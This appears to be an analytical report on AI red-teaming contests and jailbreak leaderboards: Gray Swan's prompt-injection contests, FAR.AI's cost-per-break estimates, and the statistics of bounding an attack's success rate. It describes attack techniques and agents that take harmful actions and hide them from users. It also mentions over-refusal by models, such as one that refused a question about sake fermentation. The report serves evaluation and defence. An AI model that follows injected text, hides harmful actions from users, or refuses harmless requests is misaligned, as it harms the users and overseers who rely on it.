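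Automatic graders judged most entries. Programs checked what an agent had done, such as whether it had looked up another user's number, and three language models voted on goals that needed judgement. An entrant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model, and then to a person at the AI Security Institute. Appeals corrected breaks that the graders had missed, but entrants had no reason to appeal when they were credited with a break they had not earned. The graders accepted some of these undeserved breaks. For example, in a scenario where the agent was not allowed to use French, one entrant had it repeat the word "week-end" a hundred times.

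Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over, depending on the model. One template, which an attacker could reuse just by swapping in a new harmful request, worked against Gemini 1.5 Flash on 58% of the goals and Llama 3.3 70B on 33%.

### A follow-up that required concealment

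*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up contest with 13 models, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. The contest covered only prompt injection. To succeed, an attack now had to make the agent both take the harmful action and hide it in its final answer, which is often the only part a user reads. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

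Requiring concealment makes the models look safer than they are, because an action such as sending private files to a stranger does harm even if the agent tells the user afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, but roughly three quarters of those attempts did not count because its answer failed the concealment check or another condition.

On the other hand, entrants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. This bound holds only for attackers of similar skill, since a more skilled attacker might find attacks that all 464 entrants missed.

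### The contests of late 2026

Gray Swan now repeats the prompt-injection contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer whose model takes part, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026 and four more between April and August. In October Gray Swan launched a much larger version, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it offered $300,000 in prizes, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Entrants attacked models inside agent software that companies sell, which makes the contest more realistic than the earlier ones.

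The Hazard Hunt followed from 16 to 27 November, with 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

This 0.3% is not comparable with the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the earlier contest, because the scenarios and the entrants had changed. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the best models have improved. New scenarios make a contest hard to prepare for, but they also remove the fixed reference needed to measure progress. Gray Swan could provide one by entering the same old model in every contest.

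Timing can also distort scores within a contest. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when entrants had already worked out good attacks, and this may have raised its attack success rate.

### What 0.3% means for a persistent attacker

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the two extremes of the Hazard Hunt, this gives:

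| Attempts | GPT-6.1 Terra | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 70% |
| 100 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

On a single attempt, an attacker is 38 times more likely to break Nemotron than Terra. After 1,000 attempts, the two models are almost equally likely to have been broken. So a low success rate per attempt protects well against somebody who tries once or twice, but poorly against a program that can keep trying unnoticed.

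But attempts are not independent, and the true figure for 100 attempts could be well below or well above 26%.

It could be lower because some scenarios are much harder than others, as in the coding tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose nine scenarios in ten are unbreakable and the tenth breaks on 3% of attempts. The average is still 0.3%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario has less than a 10% chance of success. The follow-up contest shows this kind of unevenness. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 7 scenarios would have remained unbroken. Instead, 24 did, though entrants probably also made fewer attempts at some scenarios than others.

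The results also depend on the attackers' skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people influenced the results disproportionately. An expert may succeed in a few attempts where a beginner might achieve almost nothing in a hundred.

The figure could be higher because attackers adjust each attempt to how the model responded to the last one, and they can reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who already has a working attack therefore has at least a 50% chance of succeeding on the next attempt, rather than 0.3%.

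Reuse also inflates the number of breaks. One entrant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks covering 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from their data, but these 63 differed by a few words, so they counted separately. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

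The tracker counts each message from an entrant as an attempt. If an attack takes five messages to succeed, the first four count as failures, so the success rate per conversation would be higher than the rate per attempt.

In one contest, Gray Swan used a different scoring rule, which required an attack to work in all of several test cases. This excluded attacks that succeeded once by luck, and about 7% of submissions passed. The rule is better for finding reliable weaknesses, but it leaves out attacks that work only some of the time, which can be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

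### How contest attacks become private benchmarks

Gray Swan keeps successful attacks and uses them to test later models. After the 2025 contest, its researchers selected up to five attacks for each combination of model and goal, 4,700 in all, and ran them on 19 models. One attack per goal broke the models on 20% to 60% of the goals, and ten per goal broke most models on nearly all the goals. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

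The Frontier Hazard Tracker applies this method continuously. Gray Swan's researchers build benchmarks from the contest attacks and run each new model on them. In December 2026 the tracker included 17 benchmarks and had reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often jailbreaks get a model to help with chemical weapons. They succeeded in 1.4% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon.

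Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data, but this protection may be incomplete. After the follow-up contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer all the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. This helps the developers fix weaknesses, but if Gray Swan puts any of those attacks in a benchmark, a developer's next model may already have trained on them. Developers that did not take part would not have that advantage.

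A saved attack is also a static attack, chosen because it beat some earlier model. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 such attacks, only 44 of which came from breaks of Claude Opus 4.5. Those 44 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks found on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A benchmark made mostly of attacks on weak models can therefore make a robust new model look better than it would in a contest. In the contest, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a clear margin, but two other models did worse on the saved attacks.

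Gray Swan can correct for this by adding attacks from each new contest. Successful attacks on the most robust models are the most valuable additions and also the rarest.

### Effort, skill and prizes

A contest brings in people with many different ideas. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and found that those that worked best against coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best against agents that use a computer screen. A small team of testers might have missed some of these strategies. Offers of reward and threats of punishment were among the three most successful strategies, though researchers had described them years earlier.

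Entrants choose where to put their effort, as in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. Gray Swan tries to spread that effort across the models by giving each entrant a different set of invented model names, listed alphabetically, so that the model at the top of the list varies. This seems to have worked fairly well in the follow-up contest, where most models had 130 to 160 attackers each.

Prizes also affect how entrants spend their effort. The 2025 contest rewarded the number of breaks, speed and the first break of a model. Rewarding the number of breaks encourages entrants to repeat a working template on easy targets, while rewarding the first break encourages them to attack models that nobody has broken yet. The 2025 prizes averaged less than $3 per break, although the best entrants earned far more than that. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a single universal jailbreak, so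 an expert with a valuable new technique may prefer to take it elsewhere.

Skilled testers are becoming harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, when a lawyer from Melbourne was the Arena's best performer. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to sustain it. Membership is also a poor guide to skill. The tracker lists 4,508 entrants next to the Hazard Hunt results, and only 1,179 of them had broken a model.

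This makes falling break rates harder to interpret. If the best attackers leave, the rates will drop even when the models have not improved. Gray Swan now offers practice challenges and training certificates to bring in new people. It could also report how the same experienced entrants do from one contest to the next, which would help separate changes in the models from changes in who takes part.

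### What the contests leave out

The published contest rates count only successful attacks, so a model that refused every request would rank first. The benchmarks that Gray Swan features in the tracker cover misuse, prompt injection, cheating on tasks, flattery and manipulative design, but not false refusals. Someone choosing a model would need other sources to judge how useful it is.

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test. More capable models were slightly harder to break, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. A capable model can also refuse too many requests, so the science scores cannot replace a measure of excessive refusal.

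### Developers pay for tests of their own models

Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes in the October and November 2026 contest. Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and runs private contests for developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios for the follow-up contest. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best, but Amazon's and Meta's did much worse, so helping with the design did not guarantee a good score.

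Gray Swan has responded to such concerns by publishing an independence policy. It also states in the tracker that its own researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result. Publishing everything would stop a sponsor from hiding a bad score, and Gray Swan has published bad scores for its partners' models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's last place among 13. But a sponsor could still influence which scenarios Gray Swan chooses, and Gray Swan might hesitate to upset customers it needs.

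Anthropic, one of the sponsors, sets a stricter standard in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Gray Swan meets this standard depends on how much of its income comes from the developers it tests. More broadly, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the independence of outside evaluators was in doubt even as Anthropic and OpenAI gave them more work.

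Gray Swan also seems to score its own product, which is a separate conflict of interest from sponsorship. In December 2026 it added a prompt-injection result for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to include the company's own protection.

Government involvement is a partial check. The British and American institutes coordinated the judging in 2025 and received the full data from the follow-up contest, so they could recalculate the published scores. They could also look for promising attacks that the graders had wrongly rejected, which a developer's rivals and customers cannot do.

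## FAR.AI's leaderboard: robustness measured as the cost of a break

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published a leaderboard that ranks flagship models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for weapons or computer hacking. Gray Swan publishes a break rate per attempt, but developers can't tell from that rate what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains FAR.AI's method.

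### 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. They wrote their own version of each, because developers often block the exact wording of well-known attacks. Twenty-three of the techniques frame the harmful request, for instance as part of a story, and 21 add supporting material, such as a claim of authority. Another 17 disguise the text, and 6 are follow-up messages. Each attack has one framing, any number of additions, at most one disguise and an optional follow-up, which allows over 100 million combinations.

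The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester composed 500 more from techniques that tend to work. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous no matter who asked, and the other half openly stated a harmful intention.

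A full run would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks in stages. To count as universal in a domain, an attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then 12 of 24 others, and finally 75% of all 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has only about a 3% chance of failing the first screen.

A language model graded the answers for compliance, relevance and the share of harmful details they contained. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. These misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. At that miss rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 76%. In biology, where the grader missed 33%, the same attack would score 67% and not count as universal. But the grader may do better on the strongest attacks if their answers are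 more plainly harmful.

### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 composed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,200 |

Experience helped the attacker a great deal. On Grok, 77% of the composed attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The composed attacks worked best in the same domains and on the same models as the random ones. Random search is therefore a low-effort way to find a model's weak points, at least for attacks built from the same techniques.

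A test without jailbreaks would not have shown the difference between the models. When Timm and colleagues asked each of the 360 questions ten times without a jailbreak, Grok answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none.

Neither Grok nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology. The grader's high miss rate there may be part of the reason, though ten composed attacks still passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Both models also had much stronger protection in that domain. Google's systems blocked at least 97% of the plain biology requests before Gemini could answer, but almost none of those about nuclear material, explosives or hacking. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained that companies had started with biology, where harmful questions are also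 easier to separate from legitimate ones.

### From a count of jailbreaks to a price

The $58 for Grok is the total spending on random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks found. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, so an appendix to the paper estimates the cost of finding the first.

The imagined attacker draws attacks in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests and stops at the first attack that works on 75% of them. A test of this length would wrongly accept an attack with a true success rate of 75% about 5% of the time, and correctly accept one with a rate of 85% about 80% of the time. The expected cost is

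$$\bar c\,\big[8+95\,\bar s\big]\times\frac{V}{W}\times D$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt and $\bar s$ is the share of attacks that pass the first screen. $V$ is the number of attacks in the pool, $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, and $D$ is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs 8 cents, one attack in ten passes the screen, and 10 of the 1,000 attacks in the pool are expected to pass both tests. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per attack on average, so each attack costs $1.40. With 100 attacks to go through, the search costs $140 before the correction.

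For the correction, Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques that every attack uses. $D$ ranges from 1, if the ten working attacks share nothing, to 10, if they are identical. If every pair overlaps by a third, $D$ is 4, and the estimate rises from $140 to $560.

Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. This seems wrong for the attacker they describe. If 10 attacks in 1,000 work, a random draw has a 1% chance of success whether or not the ten are similar. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block ten near-copies with one fix. Without the correction, Grok and Gemini would look even cheaper to break.

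The method of calculating cost also changes which domains look weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists hacking as the cheapest domain in which to break Grok, at $24. By the appendix's formula, hacking is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke, at $206, and chemical weapons is the cheapest, at $102. Grok is still cheaper to break than Gemini in all four domains by the formula, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the ranking of the domains.

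The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker is assumed to test attacks. The median cost of breaking Gemini across the domains is $3,300 if the attacker tests every attack in full, and $285 if the attacker first screens attacks with three requests. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so Timm and colleagues recommend treating them as a relative measure for anyone without it.

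The announcement overstates one result by saying that the $58 attack worked in every domain tested. The $58 figure is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak was universal in biology.

### A lower bound from finding nothing

If no attack works, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Testing 1,000 attacks is far from enough to justify that conclusion, so Timm and colleagues set $W$ to about 3 instead. If such a pool contained three working attacks on average, the chance of finding none would be $e^{-3}$, or 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 random attacks in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average.

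It is harder to see how FAR.AI got from 334 attacks to $14,200. FAR.AI gives that figure for every case without a universal jailbreak, although the models' prices differ. It also gives the same figure for the attacker who screens and for one who runs all 103 requests every time, although the second makes many more attempts.

Grok's result in biology shows the problem. Finding 63 jailbreaks at $58 each would come to about $3,650. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost at most about 9 cents. At that price, running 334 attacks on eight biology requests each would cost about $240, and the full test of every attack would cost only about $3,100.

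The true bounds for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol may be higher than Grok's, since their prices per attempt may be higher, but the paper does not list those prices. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold is therefore less certain than its counts, which show that the same 1,000 attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and none for Claude. Any such bound is also an average, so some attackers would spend much less. If 3 attacks in 1,000 worked, about one attacker in ten would find one by the time they had spent a tenth of the expected amount.

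### Other ways to count an attacker's effort

Prices change, and they are a poor measure of attacks on models that people run on their own computers. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts computing operations instead. It lets an attack revise its prompt up to ten times and records how much computation the attack has used when half the harmful requests have succeeded. The count covers the target model, any attacking model and the grader.

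FAR.AI tested ten small open models. The table compares one of them, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. Computation is in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Computation to 50% success, ordinary model | With safety training | Success within ten steps, ordinary model | With safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made disguises | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
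| Gradient search | Never reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

Safety training made attacks in ordinary language more expensive but gradient attacks cheaper. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training only on prompts in ordinary language. A single price for breaking a model would hide this difference, and FAR.AI's prices apply only to the kinds of attack it ran.

Counting operations can also make a large model look more robust simply because it takes more computation to run. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. But each step on the larger model takes about 15 times as much, so most of the increase comes from the model's size rather than better resistance. Attacks using ready-made disguises needed only 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model.

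*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) favours counting the prompts sent to the target, because outsiders can't measure the computation inside a commercial model and every prompt gives the company another chance to notice the attacker and close the account. The number of prompts allowed can change which attack looks stronger. On one small model, an attack guided by a language model succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 prompts, compared with 43.5% for random rewording. Within 100 prompts, random rewording succeeded on 96.0% and the guided attack on 91.5%.

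*TRACE* (2026) may offer the most useful comparison for somebody building a defence. It divides the average effort per request by the success rate, and compares the result with and without the defence. Suppose an attacker uses an average of 10 prompts per request and succeeds half the time against the undefended model. Each success takes 20 prompts. If the defence raises the average to 30 prompts and cuts the success rate to 10%, each success takes 300 prompts, 15 times as many. FAR.AI could not calculate this ratio, because it tested finished commercial products and had no undefended versions.

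*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort differently, by giving less credit for a jailbreak that takes more steps. Evaluators choose the size of the deduction, so two of them could score the same attack differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting compliance, harm and cost separately, with a curve of success against the number of attempts. Effort also matters when companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to use.

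### A standard based on what competitors already do

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily discovered version of the tested kinds of attack reliably gets a model to give usable help with the weapons or hacking in question. Timm and colleagues argue that this is practical because developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use in their products.

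This test of practicality is simpler than GARD's, which left the evaluator to decide how much computation or delay was too much. If competitors can sell a model with these defences, they can evidently bear the burden. A smaller company may find this harder, since the strongest defences took more than a year to develop.

Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They did not test how much each measure contributes. The two successful companies seem to rely on different combinations. Anthropic's systems blocked every plain request before Claude Fable 5 answered. OpenAI's blocked fewer than 3% of the plain chemical requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the rest itself.

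According to Timm and colleagues, failing the standard guarantees that a model lacks state-of-the-art security, but passing does not guarantee that it is secure. The first claim is well supported. Grading errors could not have produced the failures, because a universal jailbreak must succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests and the grader wrongly counts only a few per cent of failed attacks as successes. Experts did disagree about whether some chemical and explosives questions were clearly harmful, but the models refused nearly all of them when asked plainly. Better protection was also clearly possible, since two competitors withstood the same attacks.

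The graders checked whether an answer was detailed and relevant, but not whether it was correct, so a failure does not prove that the answers would help somebody build a weapon. In the interview with Cognitive Revolution, Gleave cited a study in which jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and newer work that found almost no loss in the leading models. He concluded that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make answers less accurate.

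A pass is much weaker evidence, because a model could answer 53 of the 72 requests under hundreds of different attacks and still have no universal jailbreak. Gleave also said that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks.

### The attacks left out

That expert would probably adapt each attempt to the model's earlier answers, whereas in FAR.AI's attacks even the follow-up messages are fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because searching separately for each of many attacks and requests would cost too much, but they acknowledge that such attacks can work best against the most robust models. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that FAR.AI's attacks could not break. One way to limit the cost would be to run the broad static test on every model and adaptive attacks only on those that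 pass.

Random combinations make the test harder to prepare for than a fixed list of prompts, but developers can still train against the 67 techniques. FAR.AI gave companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. If FAR.AI reuses the same techniques in a later test, a model may pass partly because of those fixes.

FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear and revise the techniques periodically. It has put off adaptive attacks until a later version and wants to check more closely whether the answers are useful. It also plans a section on models with public weights, although it has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Davies estimated that such models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

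The July results do not cover Gemini 4 Neon or GPT-6.2 Astra, which Gray Swan tested in November. Gray Swan's jailbreaks succeeded on Neon in 6.2% of attempts on biological requests, slightly more than on chemical ones. Neon may therefore lack the extra protection in biology that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the two organisations use different attacks and scoring.

### False refusals are not counted

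Timm and colleagues sent the models no harmless requests, so neither the leaderboard nor the Minimal Standard penalises models that refuse too often. The standard appeals to existing products, but this limits the problem only indirectly, because a company whose models refused too often would lose customers.

Gleave said that even a question about how sake is fermented made Claude Fable 5 switch to an older model. He doubts that such wide safety margins can work against hacking, because malicious code resembles the ordinary code that many customers pay for.

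Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques, but it does not measure how much a break costs. FAR.AI could measure false refusals by adding 360 harmless questions on the same subjects, which would increase the 60,000 first-stage attempts per model by less than 1%.

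## What tests on known attacks can say about unknown ones

FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5, and none of them was a universal jailbreak. Anyone who concludes from such a result that a defence is robust is assuming several things:

- The tested attacks are a fair sample of the attacks the defence will face.
- The sample is large enough.
- The test could have detected a weakness if there was one.
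- Future attackers will choose their attacks in the same way as the testers did.

### What a thousand failures prove

Sample size is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ attacks independently from a fixed population in which a share $p$ would work. The chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

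because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If $p$ were higher than this, a run of $n$ failures would be less than 5% likely, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that $p$ is at most about $3/n$.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%. FAR.AI also used this rule to calculate its minimum cost for breaking Claude.

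For 1,000 failed attacks the bound is 0.3%, which sounds reassuring. But 0.3% was also GPT-6.1 Terra's break rate in the Hazard Hunt, and at that rate another 1,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Larger tests help slowly:

| Failed attacks in the test | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
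| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

An evaluator needs to see about 58,000 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the next 1,000 attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing a success. The 5% figure is based on the highest success rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, and the true rate could be zero.

These figures also require the attacks to be independent, which they rarely are. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks used only 23 ways of framing a request. If only the framing mattered, the attacks would count as 23 trials when estimating how the defence handles framings FAR.AI did not include, and the upper bound would be about 12%. The other techniques in each attack do matter, so the right upper bound is probably between 0.3% and 12%.

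### Attackers don't choose at random

The formula gives the success rate of attacks drawn the same way as those in the test, but real attackers pick the ones they expect to work. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, 1.8% of random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those an experienced tester composed from the same techniques. The tester had not even tailored the attacks to Gemini. Much of the advantage came from leaving out techniques that rarely help, some of which slightly lowered the success rate of the random attacks that included them.

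If an evaluator had run only 100 random attacks on Gemini, there would have been about a 16% chance that all of them failed. The evaluator would then have reported an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. That bound would have been correct for random attacks but about 15 times too low for the experienced tester's attacks.

The same thing can happen when the attacker is a program. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the three weaker models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, which would put an upper bound of 3% on each model's success rate. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios. Running more scenarios with the weaker attackers would have tightened the bound on their success rates without revealing anything about the stronger one.

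An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by counting attackers instead of attacks. None of the 183 active testers of Anthropic's prototype found a universal jailbreak, so the evaluator can expect at most about 1.6% of similar people to find one, given similar time and rewards. Unlike a count of attempts, this accounts for the testers' skill at choosing attacks. It is still a weak guarantee, because at that rate about 8 in 500 such people would succeed. It also doesn't cover a government laboratory with a year to work on an attack, since the testers included nobody like that.

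### Estimating what remains from techniques seen once

When testers do find working attacks, they can use them to estimate how much remains undiscovered. An ecologist who keeps catching species for the first time has probably missed many others, while one who keeps catching the same ten has probably seen most of what the traps can catch. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, uses a formula that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. It is called the Good–Turing estimate:

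$$\text{chance that the next find is of a new kind}\approx\frac{f_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of finds so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once.

Suppose a contest produces 200 working attacks, which the judges sort into 25 techniques, and eight of the techniques appear only once. The estimated chance that the next working attack will use a new technique is 8/200, or 4%. If we removed each attack in turn and looked for its technique among the other 199, we would fail to find it only for the eight attacks whose technique appeared once. So for 4% of the attacks, the technique would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

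The 4% is a share of future working attacks, so it does not show how many techniques are missing. One missing technique could account for the whole 4%, or hundreds of very rare ones could. An attacker who knows a rare technique can also use it every time.

The estimate depends on how the judges sort the attacks. It is 100% if they treat every wording as a separate technique, because all 200 then appear once, and probably zero if they use only two broad groups. An entrant could also halve the estimate to 2% by submitting 200 more copies of a common attack, although nobody would have learned anything new about the defence. This is a problem for contests like Gray Swan's, where one person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks. Judges could reduce it by fixing the categories in advance and counting each technique only once per person.

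The Good–Turing estimate can be useful even when no attack has worked. In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program many generated inputs and records how it behaves. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. The first error would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. Testers can count the paths that inputs take through an ordinary program, but a conversation with a language model has no equally clear unit to count.

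The formula also assumes that the next attack comes from the same people, using the same methods, as the earlier ones. Many fuzzing programs break this assumption because they learn from each input, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the result adaptive bias and develops estimators that allow for it.

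A language model that revises its attacks after each failure has the same effect. A correction might make the estimate accurate for that search, but it could not account for a new technique published the following month. Held-out attacks give some direct evidence about such changes, but only for attacks that already exist.

### Strong defence or weak test?

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

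The $3/n$ rule accounts only for the number of failed attacks. If an automatic grader misses a quarter of the working attacks, 1,000 apparent failures count as only 750, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.4%. But if a fault in the attack software prevents it from beating any defence, even a million failures are no evidence that the defence works.

In 2022 Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to check an attack before trusting its failures. They altered a defended image classifier so that a successful attack had to exist, then ran the builder's own attack on it. The check works as follows:

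1. Take a clean picture and make randomly altered copies of it. Some have changes well within the permitted limit, and others have changes exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to give one answer for the clean picture and the slightly altered copies, and another answer for the copies at the limit.
3. Confirm that the new classifier gets all of these right. Every copy at the limit is then a successful attack, because a permitted change has altered the answer.
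4. Run the original attack from the clean picture and record whether it finds any permitted change that alters the answer.

Keeping most of the network matters because it usually preserves anything in the defence that hinders the attack, such as a scrambled gradient. The researchers repeated the steps for many pictures and passed an attack if it succeeded on at least 95% of them. They also tried about the same number of random changes. If these succeed as often as the attack does, the planted weakness was too easy to find.

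They applied the check to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. For the other two, the failed check led to the discovery of serious mistakes.

The builders of one defence had reported 60% accuracy under attack, but their attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of pictures. Their code had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of search steps from 20 to 75 let the attack find the planted weakness in every picture and reduced the defence's accuracy to about 1%.

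The other defence used a detector to reject altered pictures, but its builders had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues designed an attack that fooled the classifier while making the internal signals the picture produced resemble those of an ordinary picture. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 99% to below 12%.

For defences with detectors, the check had two versions. In one, the planted examples escape the detector, and in the other, the attack has to find examples that trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck, but is unlikely to pass both.

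The check wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the builders had set it to move away from the classifier's answer instead of the correct answer. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The check cannot catch this mistake because the altered classifier starts with every answer right. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the planted weakness was too easy to find.

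All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the study can't show how often the check would fail a sound one. The check failed four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences. Those failures may have been correct, because an attack can break a defence and still miss some of its weaknesses. A failed check is therefore a reason to improve the attack, but it doesn't measure how strong the defence is.

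The method also needs a classifier whose last layer can be replaced, so it does not transfer directly to a chatbot with filters. An evaluator could adapt the idea by making a filter ignore one unusual phrase and checking whether the attack program finds the gap. GARD's collection of deliberately flawed defences had a similar purpose.

### The same attack in different software

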